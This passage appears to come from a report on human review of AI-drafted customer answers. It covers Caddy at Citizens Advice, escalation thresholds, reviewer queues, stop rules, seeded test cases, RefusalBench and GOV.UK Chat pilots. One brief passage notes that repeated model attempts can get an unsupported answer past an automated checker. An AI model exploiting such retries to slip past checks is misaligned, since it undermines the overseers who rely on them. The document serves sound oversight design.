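Before Caddy, a trainee adviser with a difficult case messaged a supervisor and waited for help. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the new process. The adviser asks Caddy the question, and Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance and drafts a reply with links. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any edits in a box, and approves or rejects it with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The adviser then explains the approved answer to the client, who never deals with Caddy directly. If the supervisor rejects the draft, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, according to i.AI's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*.

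Six local offices tried this for four to six weeks. Supervisors approved 80% of the drafts, and response times fell from 10 minutes to 4. Stanford Law School calls that a 50% drop, though it is 60%. Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025) instead reports the average length of a phone call, which fell from 8 minutes to 4.

Stanford Law School also takes the 80% to mean that Caddy was correct eight times out of ten. But an approval rate is not an accuracy rate, because supervisors can approve wrong drafts and reject sound ones. The same 80% is compatible with very different levels of accuracy:

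| Wrong drafts that supervisors catch | Sound drafts that they reject | Drafts that are right, if they approve 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 70% | 5% | 77% |
| 30% | 5% | 40% |

In the last row, more than half of the approved answers would be wrong. Nothing suggests that Caddy was that bad, but the approval rate alone can't rule it out.

i.AI has published little more than headline results. Its project page, *Caddy*, attributes the 80% to "initial results" from a randomised trial and defines it as drafts good enough to pass on without revisions. That is stricter than approval, which can include edits. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results came from over 1,000 calls. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they felt confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say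 they could resolve the client's problem. i.AI's page leaves out "say" in the second result, which turns the advisers' opinion into an outcome.

Neither account gives the size of the groups or the share of approved answers that were wrong. i.AI doesn't appear to have published a full evaluation of Caddy. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) promises only "some details", and *Building better frontline services*, a later i.AI page, links to a full report for a project on prescribing medicines but only to a Sky News story for Caddy. The later page also gives Caddy a 90% approval rating, but this comes from advisers, so it doesn't show an improvement on the supervisors' 80%.

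Reviewing everything also left advisers waiting for supervisors. Some wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the Caddy team began to explore this for experienced advisers. It also planned a bank of vetted answers that would need no further review. In *Building Caddy*, an account by the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice nevertheless defended the supervisor's role as "a crucial safeguard". i.AI's earlier page says advisers and supervisors always review Caddy's output, while the later one says Caddy sends responses for human checks "when needed". That could be a change of policy or just looser wording.

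Advisers who approve Caddy's answers themselves are probably less likely than a supervisor to notice a mistake, because they consult Caddy when they are unsure of the answer. Self-approval could still be reasonable for questions that Caddy rarely gets wrong, or where a mistake does little harm.

### When a review is worth its cost

The shop can make the same judgement for each draft by comparing the expected cost of releasing it with the expected cost of reviewing it. The comparison needs six quantities:

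- *p* is the chance that the draft is wrong.
- *q* is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong draft.
- *f* is the chance that the reviewer rejects a sound one.
- *W* is the cost of a wrong answer that reaches the customer.
- *R* is the cost of a review.
- *F* is the cost of rejecting a sound answer.

If the shop releases the draft, its expected cost is *pW*. If it sends the draft to a reviewer, it pays *R*, still suffers the wrong answers that the reviewer misses, and sometimes loses a sound one:

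Cost of review = *R* + *p*(1 − *q*)*W* + (1 − *p*)*fF*

Review is cheaper when this total is less than *pW*. Subtracting *p*(1 − *q*)*W* from both sides gives the escalation rule:

Escalate when *pqW* > *R* + (1 − *p*)*fF*

The left side is the harm that review can be expected to prevent, and the right side is what review costs. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > (*R* + *fF*) ÷ (*qW* + *fF*)

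Suppose a wrong answer costs the shop £100, a review costs £3, rejecting a sound answer costs £10, and the reviewer rejects 5% of sound answers. If the reviewer catches 70% of wrong answers, review is worthwhile when the chance that an answer is wrong exceeds 3.5 ÷ 70.5, or about 5%. If the reviewer catches only 30%, that threshold rises to 3.5 ÷ 30.5, or about 11%. A weaker reviewer should receive fewer cases because each review prevents less harm.

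The cost of a mistake matters even more. A customer might ask about returning an £8 charging cable or a £900 laptop. If a wrong answer costs about as much as the item, and the other figures stay the same, the thresholds are:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold if *q* = 0.7 | Threshold if *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| £8 | 57% | Never escalate |
| £100 | 5% | 11% |
| £900 | 0.6% | 1.3% |

A single confidence threshold for every question would therefore waste reviews on cables and release too many wrong answers about laptops.

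By the same rule, if a mistake costs £100 and a review costs £3, it isn't worth sending a draft to a reviewer who would catch less than 3% of errors, even if the draft is certain to be wrong. A reviewer who sees a lapsed page without its date or owner may catch that few. The shop should then improve the record, which raises *q*, before it sends the reviewer more cases.

The hardest quantity to know is *p*, because answers with a 95% confidence score aren't necessarily right 95% of the time. To estimate it, the shop can group past answers by confidence score and other warning signs, have someone check a sample from each group, and count the errors. The sample has to include answers that went straight to customers, since escalated answers are likely to be worse. Estimating *q* and *f* takes a separate test with known faults.

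The formula also assumes that a reviewer who catches an error replaces it with a correct answer. If reviewers sometimes replace one mistake with another, *q* should count only successful corrections.

### Choosing between the machine and the person

The simplest way to decide which answers go to a person is selective prediction. The system abstains when its estimated risk of error is too high, as in the method from Joren and colleagues. But the threshold for abstaining doesn't depend on what happens to the questions the system declines, so it would be the same for a good reviewer and a poor one.

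Learning to defer also takes the person's likely performance into account. The system learns from past cases which kinds of question the person handles better than the model, and sends similar ones to that person. For example, two drafts might each have an 8% chance of being wrong, with £100 at stake. One concerns an ordinary time limit, and the reviewer would catch 70% of mistakes, so review is worthwhile. The other concerns a laptop bought on credit, and the same reviewer would catch only 30%, so review costs more than it saves. The second question should go to someone in the finance team if they would catch more mistakes. The system needs many past cases with both the person's answer and the correct one, and what it learns can become outdated when staff change.

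*Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) proposes giving a system authority in stages. At first, people make the decisions while the system drafts answers they don't see. When its drafts agree with people's final decisions more than 70% of the time, over at least 30 comparisons, it starts showing them where it disagrees. Above 80% agreement, it answers by itself and consults a person only when it finds too little evidence. If agreement falls below 55%, it returns to the first stage.

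They tested this on 2,000 invented support tickets, spread over four quarters in which the correct answers to some questions changed. The people were also simulated, and included an expert who was reliable in one subject and an intern who often gave outdated answers. When 40% of tickets in each later quarter concerned changed answers, the staged system's final error rate was 9.5% to 10.5%, depending on its settings. The error rate was 14.0% for a simpler system that answered whenever it didn't abstain, and 17.2% for the people alone. When 10% of tickets were affected, the staged system did no better than the simpler one, and did worse with some settings.

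The staged system did better than the simpler one in the harder test, but it gave the final answer to 26% to 36% of tickets, compared with 60% for the simpler system. The simulated people also accepted a disputed suggestion only if another model judged it correct, which is an optimistic assumption about real staff.

An 80% standard would be far too low for the shop. Agreement measures how often the model matches people, who can be wrong. Even if 80% agreement meant 80% accuracy, one answer in five would be wrong. With £100 at stake, that 20% error rate is well above both the 5% and 11% thresholds, so every answer should still go to a reviewer.

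A system can also keep its permission to answer alone after the evidence for that permission is out of date. Once it answers alone, its answers are compared with people's only when someone flags an error, so its record otherwise stops changing. Mazzoni and Failla therefore sent the first 100 tickets of each quarter back to a trusted decision-maker. Citizens Advice would need a similar check for self-approval or its bank of vetted answers, since a benefit rule can change after a supervisor has approved the answer.

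### Triggers that override the score

Some questions should go to a person whatever the estimate of *p*. A customer who says her laptop's battery has swollen needs advice about a fire risk, even if the assistant is 99% sure of the returns policy. The shop could also escalate every threat of legal action and every request for a human. It should do the same whenever the triggers for missing, conflicting or lapsed passages are met, because those faults can make both the model's answer and its confidence score wrong.

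GOV.UK Chat has fixed limits on what it handles, though they lead to a refusal or a block, not necessarily to a person. Which? reports that the chatbot must not act as a professional adviser on tax, financial or legal matters. It also blocks personal information such as phone numbers and bank details, and declines questions unrelated to government.

A question that falls exactly on a limit may also need a fixed trigger. Which? asked GOV.UK Chat whether a person starts paying tax at £12,570 a year. It correctly said no, because tax starts a penny higher, but Which? warned that the answer could still mislead. The shop could have a person check any question that arrives on the 13th, 14th or 15th day of a 14-day limit, when a misunderstanding about how to count days would change the answer.

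Other questions have no answer in the documents. In a three-month experiment at the Department for Education, the digital agency dxw tested an assistant for specialists who answer questions from regional officers. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* concludes that such assistants can't answer questions that require judgement, context or discussion with other teams. For the shop, "Will you make an exception for me?" is one such question.

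Every fixed trigger takes up reviewers' time, so the shop should count how often each one fires and how often the reviewer changes the result. A trigger for the word "battery" would catch the question about the swollen battery, but also hundreds of questions about battery life.

### What a distribution-free guarantee promises

Some methods for setting thresholds come with a "distribution-free" guarantee, which holds without assuming a particular shape for the scores or errors. The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, but the system can then release fewer answers.

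Suppose the shop wants to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of its released answers are wrong. It fixes a threshold in advance, takes 200 recent answers that pass it, and has experts check them. If the true error rate were 5% or higher, the experts would find four or fewer errors less than 3% of the time, and five or fewer up to about 6% of the time. The shop can therefore adopt the threshold if the experts find at most four errors, but not if they find five, which is 2.5% of the sample.

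The guarantee holds only if future questions come from the same mix as the 200 and the experts labeled those 200 correctly. If the shop changes its returns policy in January, a test from December no longer applies. Trying 20 thresholds and keeping the best also weakens the guarantee unless the calculation allows for the extra attempts.

The guarantee also applies to the average error rate over all released answers. Suppose 95% of them concern ordinary goods and have a 2% error rate, while the other 5% concern laptops bought on credit and have a 40% error rate. The overall rate is 3.9%, which satisfies the guarantee despite the high error rate for laptops. The shop would need a separate check or a fixed trigger for the laptop answers.

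### How many cases one reviewer can handle

The escalation rule treats each draft separately, but reviews compete for the same person's time. Suppose one reviewer can handle μ cases an hour and λ cases arrive. If they arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

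Mean wait in hours = λ ÷ (μ(μ − λ))

For a reviewer who can handle 12 cases an hour:

| Cases arriving per hour | Time the reviewer is busy | Mean wait | Cases that wait more than an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | About 0.1% |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes | 4% |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes | 34% |

When cases arrive at 11 an hour instead of 9, the average wait rises from 15 minutes to 55. At 12 an hour, the queue tends to keep growing. A second reviewer taking cases from the same queue would cut the wait at 11 an hour to a little over one minute.

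These are long-run averages, and real queues can be worse. Breaks cut capacity, and cases often arrive in bursts, because one missing page can trigger dozens of escalations in an afternoon. A rushed reviewer may also catch fewer errors. Caddy's four-minute responses therefore depended partly on how busy the supervisors were, and might become slower if the number of questions rose sharply.

The shop can include the cost of the delay in *R*. If a 55-minute wait costs it £4 in goodwill, *R* rises from £3 to £7, and the threshold for a good reviewer with £100 at stake rises from about 5% to about 11%. Fewer drafts then qualify for review, which shortens the queue.

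When there are still too many cases to review, the shop should rank the drafts by how much a review is expected to save. Sorting by confidence alone would put a cable question with a 50% chance of error ahead of a laptop question with a 4% chance, even though a good reviewer saves about £22 on average after costs on the laptop question and loses about 45p on the cable question.

Answers flagged by a fixed trigger should stay in the review queue however long it gets. If these answers alone fill the reviewer's time, the shop needs another reviewer or fewer automatic answers. Releasing a reply about a swollen battery without review because the reviewer is busy would defeat the purpose of the trigger.

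### Revising the draft automatically first

Having the model revise a doubtful draft before anyone sees it can also shorten the queue. *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) tested revision on 25,870 factual questions. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first answered from memory. The system then retrieved five passages and asked the same model to revise its answer using them. The researchers repeated this with three search methods.

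Revision turned 9.3% to 13.4% of all drafts from wrong to right and 3.1% to 3.3% from right to wrong. In one harmful case, the draft correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife. The top passage confirmed this but also mentioned Anne of Cleves, whom the revised answer named instead.

On average, revision helped because more than half of the first drafts were wrong. It corrected about 18% to 26% of the wrong drafts and made about 6% to 7% of the right ones wrong. If those rates held for every draft, revision would do more good than harm only for drafts with at least a 20% to 27% chance of being wrong. The shop's drafts already use retrieved passages and should mostly be less likely than that to be wrong, so revising all of them could easily lower accuracy.

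A trained model can be more selective about which answers to revise. The researchers trained one to use the question, draft answer and retrieved passages to predict whether a revision would fix or spoil the draft. Using the model to choose which answers to revise raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 points over revising all of them, but still allowed 38% to 46% of the harmful revisions.

Having the model write a fresh answer from the passages, without seeing its first draft, was more useful than having it revise the draft. Choosing between the draft and a fresh answer was about two points more accurate than choosing between the draft and a revision, and at least four points more accurate with another model, OLMo. Adding the revision as a third option brought no significant gain. The drafts in these tests came from the model's memory, so the exact figures wouldn't carry over to the shop. Kashani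 Motlagh and colleagues left the question of escalating answers to a person for later work.

The shop should therefore generate a new answer only when it has new evidence, such as a rule that a wider search found. The new answer should go through every check again, and the reviewer should see both versions if the case still needs a person.

Repeated attempts can also get an unsupported answer past the checker. Suppose the checker passes 20% of unsupported answers, and the model keeps producing them. If the checks are independent, at least one of three attempts will pass 49% of the time. Limiting the model to one new attempt reduces this risk.

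### From trigger to decision

The system can apply the triggers in this order:

1. Check the customer's message for safety risks, legal threats and requests for a person.
2. After the search, check for technical faults and for missing, conflicting or lapsed passages.
3. After drafting, check each claim against its passage.
4. Compare the chance of error with the threshold for that kind of question.

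This order puts urgent cases first and the uncertain estimate last. But the system shouldn't stop checking after the first trigger fires. If the customer with the swollen battery also asks for a refund, and the only returns page has lapsed, the reviewer needs to know about both the battery and the lapsed page. A reviewer told only about the battery could give the right safety advice and then copy the wrong time limit from the returns page.

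If a question is vague, the assistant should ask the customer to clarify it before involving a reviewer. Unclear questions led to poorer answers in the Caddy pilot, and the team planned to have Caddy ask follow-up questions.

The handover should include the reasons for escalation, everything the assistant has told the customer, and a deadline. The reviewer also needs the search results, even when a fixed trigger means the assistant shouldn't answer. At the Department for Education, the assistant couldn't answer questions that depended on local circumstances, but it helped the experts who could answer them by finding the relevant national guidance.

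The customer needs a message too. For the laptop with the swollen battery, it might read, "A member of staff will reply by 3 p.m. Please don't charge the laptop or post it to us." The message should not contain the draft answer, because the customer could act on it before the reviewer decides.

Caddy's two buttons and comment box suit a supervisor advising a colleague. The shop's reviewer needs a few more options because the reply goes straight to a customer. They should be able to approve the draft unchanged, correct it, reject it and write a new one, ask the customer a question, or pass the case to someone with more authority or knowledge. The software should record corrected drafts separately from those approved unchanged, since the corrections show what was wrong. Passing a case on should be easy, or a reviewer who doesn't know the answer may approve the draft just to clear it.

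### When nobody responds

Every escalation rule also needs a default action for when the deadline passes. A reviewer with a busy queue would often miss a one-hour deadline. At 11 arrivals an hour, about a third of cases wait more than an hour before the reviewer opens them.

Releasing the draft automatically when no reviewer responds would treat silence as approval, but leaving the customer without an answer also does harm. Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot* describes Citizens Advice research on people who tried to deal with essential services without access to a human adviser. Of these, 44% had delays in resolving their problem and 14% gave up.

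Releasing the draft costs less than missing the deadline only when *pW*, the expected cost of a wrong answer, is less than *D*, the cost of giving no answer in time. Suppose a draft has an 8% chance of being wrong and missing the deadline costs £5. For the £8 cable, the expected cost of releasing the draft is 64p, so the shop could send it with a clear note that nobody has checked it. For the £900 laptop, it is £72, so the shop should hold the draft. If a fixed trigger caused the escalation, the shop should never release the draft by default, because *p* was not the reason for escalating it.

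A held case should go to a second named person, and the customer should receive a new time and a phone number. The log should list the case as unanswered, because recording it as approved would inflate an overworked reviewer's approval rate.

### When to stop the whole service

A fault in the search can affect hundreds of customers before reviewers notice the pattern. The shop can watch for this by counting how often the search returns nothing. If this normally happens in 4% of searches, the shop should expect 20 empty results in every 500. The standard deviation, which measures the usual variation around that number, is:

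√(500 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 4.4

Three standard deviations above 20 is about 33.1, so 34 or more empty results would trigger the stop rule. If searches are independent, that many occur by chance in about 0.2% of batches. A shop that runs one batch a day would average less than one false alarm a year.

The rule is good at detecting large faults. It triggers in about 86% of batches if the rate of empty results doubles to 8%, but in only about a quarter if the rate rises to 6%, so a smaller fault could go unnoticed for days. Checking the latest 500 searches after every new question would find faults sooner but produce more false alarms. The searches also may not be independent. For example, if the shop advertises a product before anyone loads its page, many customers will ask the same unanswerable question.

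When the rule triggers, the system should stop automatic answers and alert the person in charge of the service. That person can run a few searches with known results. If only laptop questions fail, the shop can restore the assistant for other products while someone repairs the fault.

Counting empty results won't detect an out-of-date page, because the search returns it as usual. The shop therefore needs a second rule, based on confirmed errors. The shop could stop all answers about time limits when returns staff report two wrong promises in a day, and stop the whole service after a single dangerous answer about a battery.

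The fallback must not depend on the same few reviewers. If the assistant normally receives 60 questions an hour and the shop sends them all to a reviewer who can handle 12, the queue will grow by 48 an hour. The shop should direct most customers to its current policy pages and a phone line, and keep the reviewer for urgent cases. It should restart the assistant only after someone has found the cause and rerun the searches that failed.

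## Testing the rules and the reviewers

If a rule escalates few answers and reviewers reject few of those, either the assistant is accurate or the checks are missing its errors. The organization can't tell which from the log, but it can find out by adding seeded cases, which are test items with known faults, and seeing whether the rule or the reviewer catches them.

### One question, five versions

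The simplest way to make seeded cases is to take a question the system answers correctly and change one thing at a time. Suppose a customer writes, "I bought a camera 17 days ago. Can I return it?" The search finds the current returns page, which allows 14 days, and the assistant correctly says no.

| Version | What the search can find | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The current 14-day page | Answer "no" |
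| Harmless addition | The current page, and the 2024 page marked "replaced in January 2026" | Answer "no" |
| Key passage removed | Pages on delivery and repairs | Search once more, then abstain and escalate as "missing" |
| Contradiction added | The current page, and another department's current page that allows 30 days for cameras | Escalate as "conflict", with both sentences |
| Outdated replacement | Only the 2024 page, which allows 30 days and has no owner or end date | Hold the reply and escalate as "validity unknown" |

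The purchase date matters because the wrong pages change the answer from "no" to "yes" for a customer who asks 17 days after buying. A customer who asks after 10 days would get a "yes" from either the right or the wrong pages.

The first two versions prevent a rule from passing by escalating everything. Such a rule would get three of the five right, and a rule that never escalates would get two. The shop should therefore count a set as passed only if the system handles all five versions correctly. It should also run each version several times, because a model's answers can vary.

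The tester can change the passages given to the model, which tests only the model, or change a test copy of the whole collection, which also tests the search. Before changing the collection, the tester must look for other copies of the information being changed. If the 14-day rule also appears on a help page, a wider search will find it, and the model is then right to answer.

### RefusalBench

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) automated this method in *RefusalBench*. They started with 100 questions for a benchmark with one document per question and 100 for a benchmark with several. Language models then altered the questions or passages in 176 ways, covering six kinds of uncertainty. In one case, a model replaced the East India Company in a question with "the company" and added a sentence about the Dutch East India Company to the passage. Leading models could answer the original questions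 from the original passages, so a failure on an altered version probably came from the alteration.

Each kind of fault has three intensities. At the lowest, a competent model should answer despite the change, as with the harmless addition in the camera set. At the other two, it should decline to answer and name the kind of fault.

Muhamed and colleagues tested over 30 models and variants. The best result for declining with the right reason was 73.0% on single documents (Claude Sonnet 4) and 47.4% on several (DeepSeek-R1). These are averages across models for the cases they should have declined:

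| Fault | Answered anyway: one document | Answered anyway: several | Right reason: one document | Right reason: several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 50% | 32% | 31% | 38% |
| Contradiction | 12% | 44% | 83% | 42% |
| Missing information | 12% | 57% | 88% | 29% |
| False premise in the question | 4% | 12% | 53% | 53% |
| Wrong level of detail | 6% | 53% | 8% | 3% |
| Request for an opinion or prediction | 10% | 33% | 50% | 26% |

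The headline figure of under 50% on several documents counts a refusal with the wrong reason as a failure, although a model can detect a fault without naming it correctly. On single documents, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it named the right fault in 54.1% of its refusals. It also declined more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

A shop should score a model's ability to hold back a bad answer separately from its ability to identify the fault. A model that gives the wrong reason still keeps the bad answer from the customer, but it may send the reviewer to look for a missing page when the problem is a conflict between two pages. When models gave the wrong reason, they most often reported another fault as missing information.

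The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The researchers gave the tested models the passages directly, so the results don't measure faults in the search.

### Why test sets wear out

A fixed test set becomes less useful over time. Customers start asking about new products, and good systems eventually pass nearly every old case. Staff also adjust the system until it passes, sometimes by fixing only the case that failed. Government Digital Service staff say they avoid fixes aimed at specific questions on GOV.UK Chat because every improvement has to work across all the topics the chatbot covers.

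Muhamed and colleagues express the problem as a formula. If a fixed set has *n* cases, the chance that its score is wrong by more than *ε* is at most:

2 × exp(−2*n*(*ε* − Δ)²)

Here Δ is how far performance on current questions has drifted from performance on the questions the set was drawn from. With 1,000 cases and a tolerance of five points, the limit is about 1.3% with no drift but 90% with a drift of three points. If the drift reaches five points, the formula gives no guarantee, and adding more old cases won't help.

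The shop can write new cases each month from recent questions and hide some of them from the people who adjust the system. It should also keep a small set of cases unchanged, since the score on new cases might fall only because they are harder.

### Why invented faults may be easier

Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations may not capture the messy, partly contradictory sources found in real collections. Their selection process may add to the problem, because they kept a case only if four models all approved it. Of the multi-document cases that GPT-4o wrote, Claude Sonnet 4 approved 48.7% and Amazon's Nova Pro approved 99.6%. Requiring all four to agree removes bad cases but probably also removes subtle ones.

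It also favours faults that models can easily write. At medium intensity, the multi-document benchmark has 164 false premises but 14 ambiguities. An average score therefore depends partly on which cases remained, and a shop's real faults will occur in different proportions.

Real errors from the shop's log are a better source of test cases. An expired returns page makes sense, unlike some of GRAB-RAG's substitutions, so the shop should put the 2024 page back into the test copy and repeat the questions the AI got wrong.

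### Right answers from bad evidence

In the version with two conflicting pages, the model might happen to follow the 14-day page and say no. A test that scores only the answer would mark this as correct, although the rule should have escalated the case.

González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, propose an audit that examines the documents, the retrieved passages and the answer separately. For the documents, a model extracts each fact with its source, subject, attribute and value, such as "2026 page, cameras, return period, 14 days". A conflict exists if two documents give different values for the same subject and attribute. The audit identifies the documents responsible and calculates:

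Consistency between documents = 1 − (subject-attribute pairs in conflict ÷ all subject-attribute pairs)

If the shop's pages contain 200 such pairs and four are in conflict, the score is 0.98. Even with a score that high, one of the four conflicts could be over the return period for every product, so the list of conflicts is more useful than the score. The matching ignores only differences in capital letters and accents, so it would count "14 days" and "two weeks" as a conflict. It could also miss a real conflict if one page uses "cameras" and another uses "photo equipment".

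The audit then measures the average and spread of the passages' similarity scores, and a model judges whether the answer fits the question and the passages. The researchers tested 100 combinations of questions and collections. In several, the retrieved passages contradicted each other but the answer still matched the reference. The collection with the highest average similarity also had the lowest average answer score.

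This shows that correct answers can hide conflicting evidence, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. The same model, Mistral Small 4, extracted the facts, wrote the answers and judged them. González and Díaz work for Mentomy and used its product for the tests.

### Measuring the rule and the reviewer together

Suppose the assistant drafts 2,000 answers, of which 100 are flawed. The rule flags 80 of the flawed answers and 190 sound ones. Reviewers catch 70% of the flawed answers they see.

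| Route | Answers | Flawed | Flawed and stopped | Flawed and released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 270 | 80 | 56 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 1,730 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 2,000 | 100 | 56 | 44 |

The rule flags 80% of flawed answers and reviewers catch 70% of those, so the end-to-end catch rate is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. Someone who tested only the rule would report 80%, although 44 of every 100 flawed answers still reach customers. The 70% must be measured on answers the rule has flagged, because reviewers may find the faults in those answers easier or harder to catch than faults in others. The escalation inequality also uses this reviewer catch rate.

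If reviewers approve all the sound answers, they release 214 flagged answers, of which 24 (11%) are flawed, compared with 1.2% of the answers nobody reviewed. A label such as "checked by our staff" would therefore appear on the answers more likely to be flawed.

The shop can also use the table to decide what to improve. If the rule flagged 90 of the flawed answers, reviewers would stop 63. If reviewers caught 80% of the 80 flawed answers they already see, they would stop 64. Training reviewers might be the better choice, because a more sensitive rule would probably also flag more sound answers.

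### Checking the unflagged answers

The shop can't calculate the rule's 80% from flagged answers alone, because it also needs to know how many flawed answers the rule missed. Experts therefore have to check a random sample of the unflagged answers. They also have to check a sample of the answers that reviewers approved, or the shop will count the 24 mistakes among them as sound.

Suppose experts check 300 of the 1,730 unflagged answers and find three flawed ones. The best estimate for the whole group is about 17 flawed answers, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 50. The rule's catch rate could therefore be anywhere from 62% to 95%. The shop would need a much larger sample, or results combined over several months, to know whether a change to the rule had helped.

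### How many seeded cases are enough

Seeded cases make rare faults easier to test. If a trigger misses 2% of cases of some kind, the chance that it catches 149 independent cases in a row is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 4.9%. If the trigger catches all 149, the shop can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 2%.

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
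| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

A test with a miss can still be useful, but it needs more cases. To show a miss rate below 2%, the shop needs 236 cases if it allows one miss and 313 if it allows two. It has to choose the number in advance, because adding cases after each miss until the result looks good weakens the conclusion.

The cases must also be independent. If a tester copies the camera question 149 times and changes only the product name, one weakness could affect every copy. The 1,600 cases in RefusalBench's single-document benchmark come from only 100 questions, so they provide less evidence than 1,600 unrelated cases would. Passing 149 tests on missing pages also provides no evidence about performance on lapsed pages.

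Reviewers will rarely pass 149 cases without a mistake, so the shop should estimate their catch rate instead. If they catch 35 of 50 seeded faults, their true rate is plausibly between about 55% and 82%. If they catch 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%. Scores for individual reviewers will be even less certain, so they are a poor basis for ranking staff.

### Reviewers who seldom meet a fault

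People may also become worse at finding faults when faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* for tasks in which people look for a particular object in an image. In an example from a talk by Wolfe (WBUR, 2011), 20 X-rayed bags contain weapons. A typical participant misses about four of them when there are 40 bags in total, and eight or nine when there are 1,000.

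Experts can have the same difficulty. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the 100 cases as one set, they missed 12%. Cancer was rarer in the screening work, but the second reading also took place outside normal clinical work, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

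How often each kind of target appears seems to matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of these rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. The cause of the effect is also uncertain. The usual explanations are that people stop searching too soon or become less willing to report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention.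 If they are right, shorter shifts might help reviewers.

None of these studies tested people who compare answers with documents, so applying their results to a shop's reviewers is an extrapolation. In the worked example, about 30% of flagged answers are flawed, so flaws are not rare among them. Staff who approve every draft would find faults in 5% of drafts, and staff who sample unflagged answers would find faults in about 1% of those. The escalation rule may therefore help reviewers stay alert by removing most of the sound answers from what they review. But a reviewer who finds many missing pages may still stop looking for unusual errors, such as "41 days" typed for "14 days".

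### Do seeded cases help reviewers?

Seeding can measure how many faults reviewers catch and also increase the number they see. If a reviewer checks 300 unflagged answers and three or four are flawed, adding 30 answers with seeded faults would raise the share of flawed answers from about 1% to about 10%.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar idea with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The target appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. Extra trials with a known target, followed by feedback, helped the students find more targets in the ordinary trials. In a later experiment with two targets, 81 students found 68.7% without the extra trials and 74.4% with them.

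When students looked for both T and O but the extra trials contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often. A shop that seeds only missing pages should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at noticing lapsed ones.

Students' performance on the less frequent target improved only when they received feedback, which wasn't necessary for the more frequent target. The shop should therefore tell reviewers immediately when they have missed a seeded fault and show them the sentence that reveals it.

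The studies differ on false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also led people to report more targets that weren't there. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, but their task was so clear that people almost never made that mistake. Questions about returns are less clear-cut, so the shop should also seed some sound answers and count how many the reviewers reject.

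### Objections to seeding

Reviewers may feel deceived if they spend ten minutes helping a customer who doesn't exist. The shop can tell them in advance that it uses seeded cases, without saying which ones, and reveal each one as soon as the reviewer has decided it. Becker and colleagues describe a similar system used in airports, which projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners when they have found one. Screeners said it made the work more engaging. But those whose monthly scores fall too low must take further training. If a shop used seeded cases that way, reviewers might start rejecting anything doubtful to protect their scores.

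Seeded cases also make real customers wait longer. If a reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour and receives nine, adding one seeded case an hour raises the average wait from 15 minutes to 25, assuming the reviewer takes cases in order. The shop can reduce the delay by adding seeded cases only when the queue is short, but it will then learn little about how reviewers perform under pressure.

Artificial cases may also be easy to recognise. If every invented customer lacks an order number, reviewers will learn to look for that instead of reading the passages. The shop can avoid this by using old questions with the personal details changed. It must also make sure that test cases don't affect anything outside the review software. Otherwise, a reviewer might ask customer service to withdraw a real page because of a fault that exists only in the test.

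### How GDS tested GOV.UK Chat

The testing of GOV.UK Chat before release is unusually well documented. The first experiment had five phases of about two weeks each, according to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) by the Government Digital Service (GDS). The first three phases were internal, and during them colleagues tried to make the system misbehave. A dozen users then tried it, and GDS invited 1,000 people to the last phase.

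Nearly 70% of the 157 people who answered a survey found the AI's answers useful, but experts judged that the answers weren't accurate enough for GOV.UK. Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the government's website. These findings are a reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of accuracy.

Two public pilots followed, and the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the main results:

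| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Web pilot | 10,136 users, 23,838 questions |
| App pilot | 641 users, 2,670 questions in four weeks |
| Accuracy, from the first benchmark to the latest | 76% to 90% |
| Questions within its scope that it answered | 88% |
| Average time to answer | 10.7 seconds |
| App users who found it useful | 73% |
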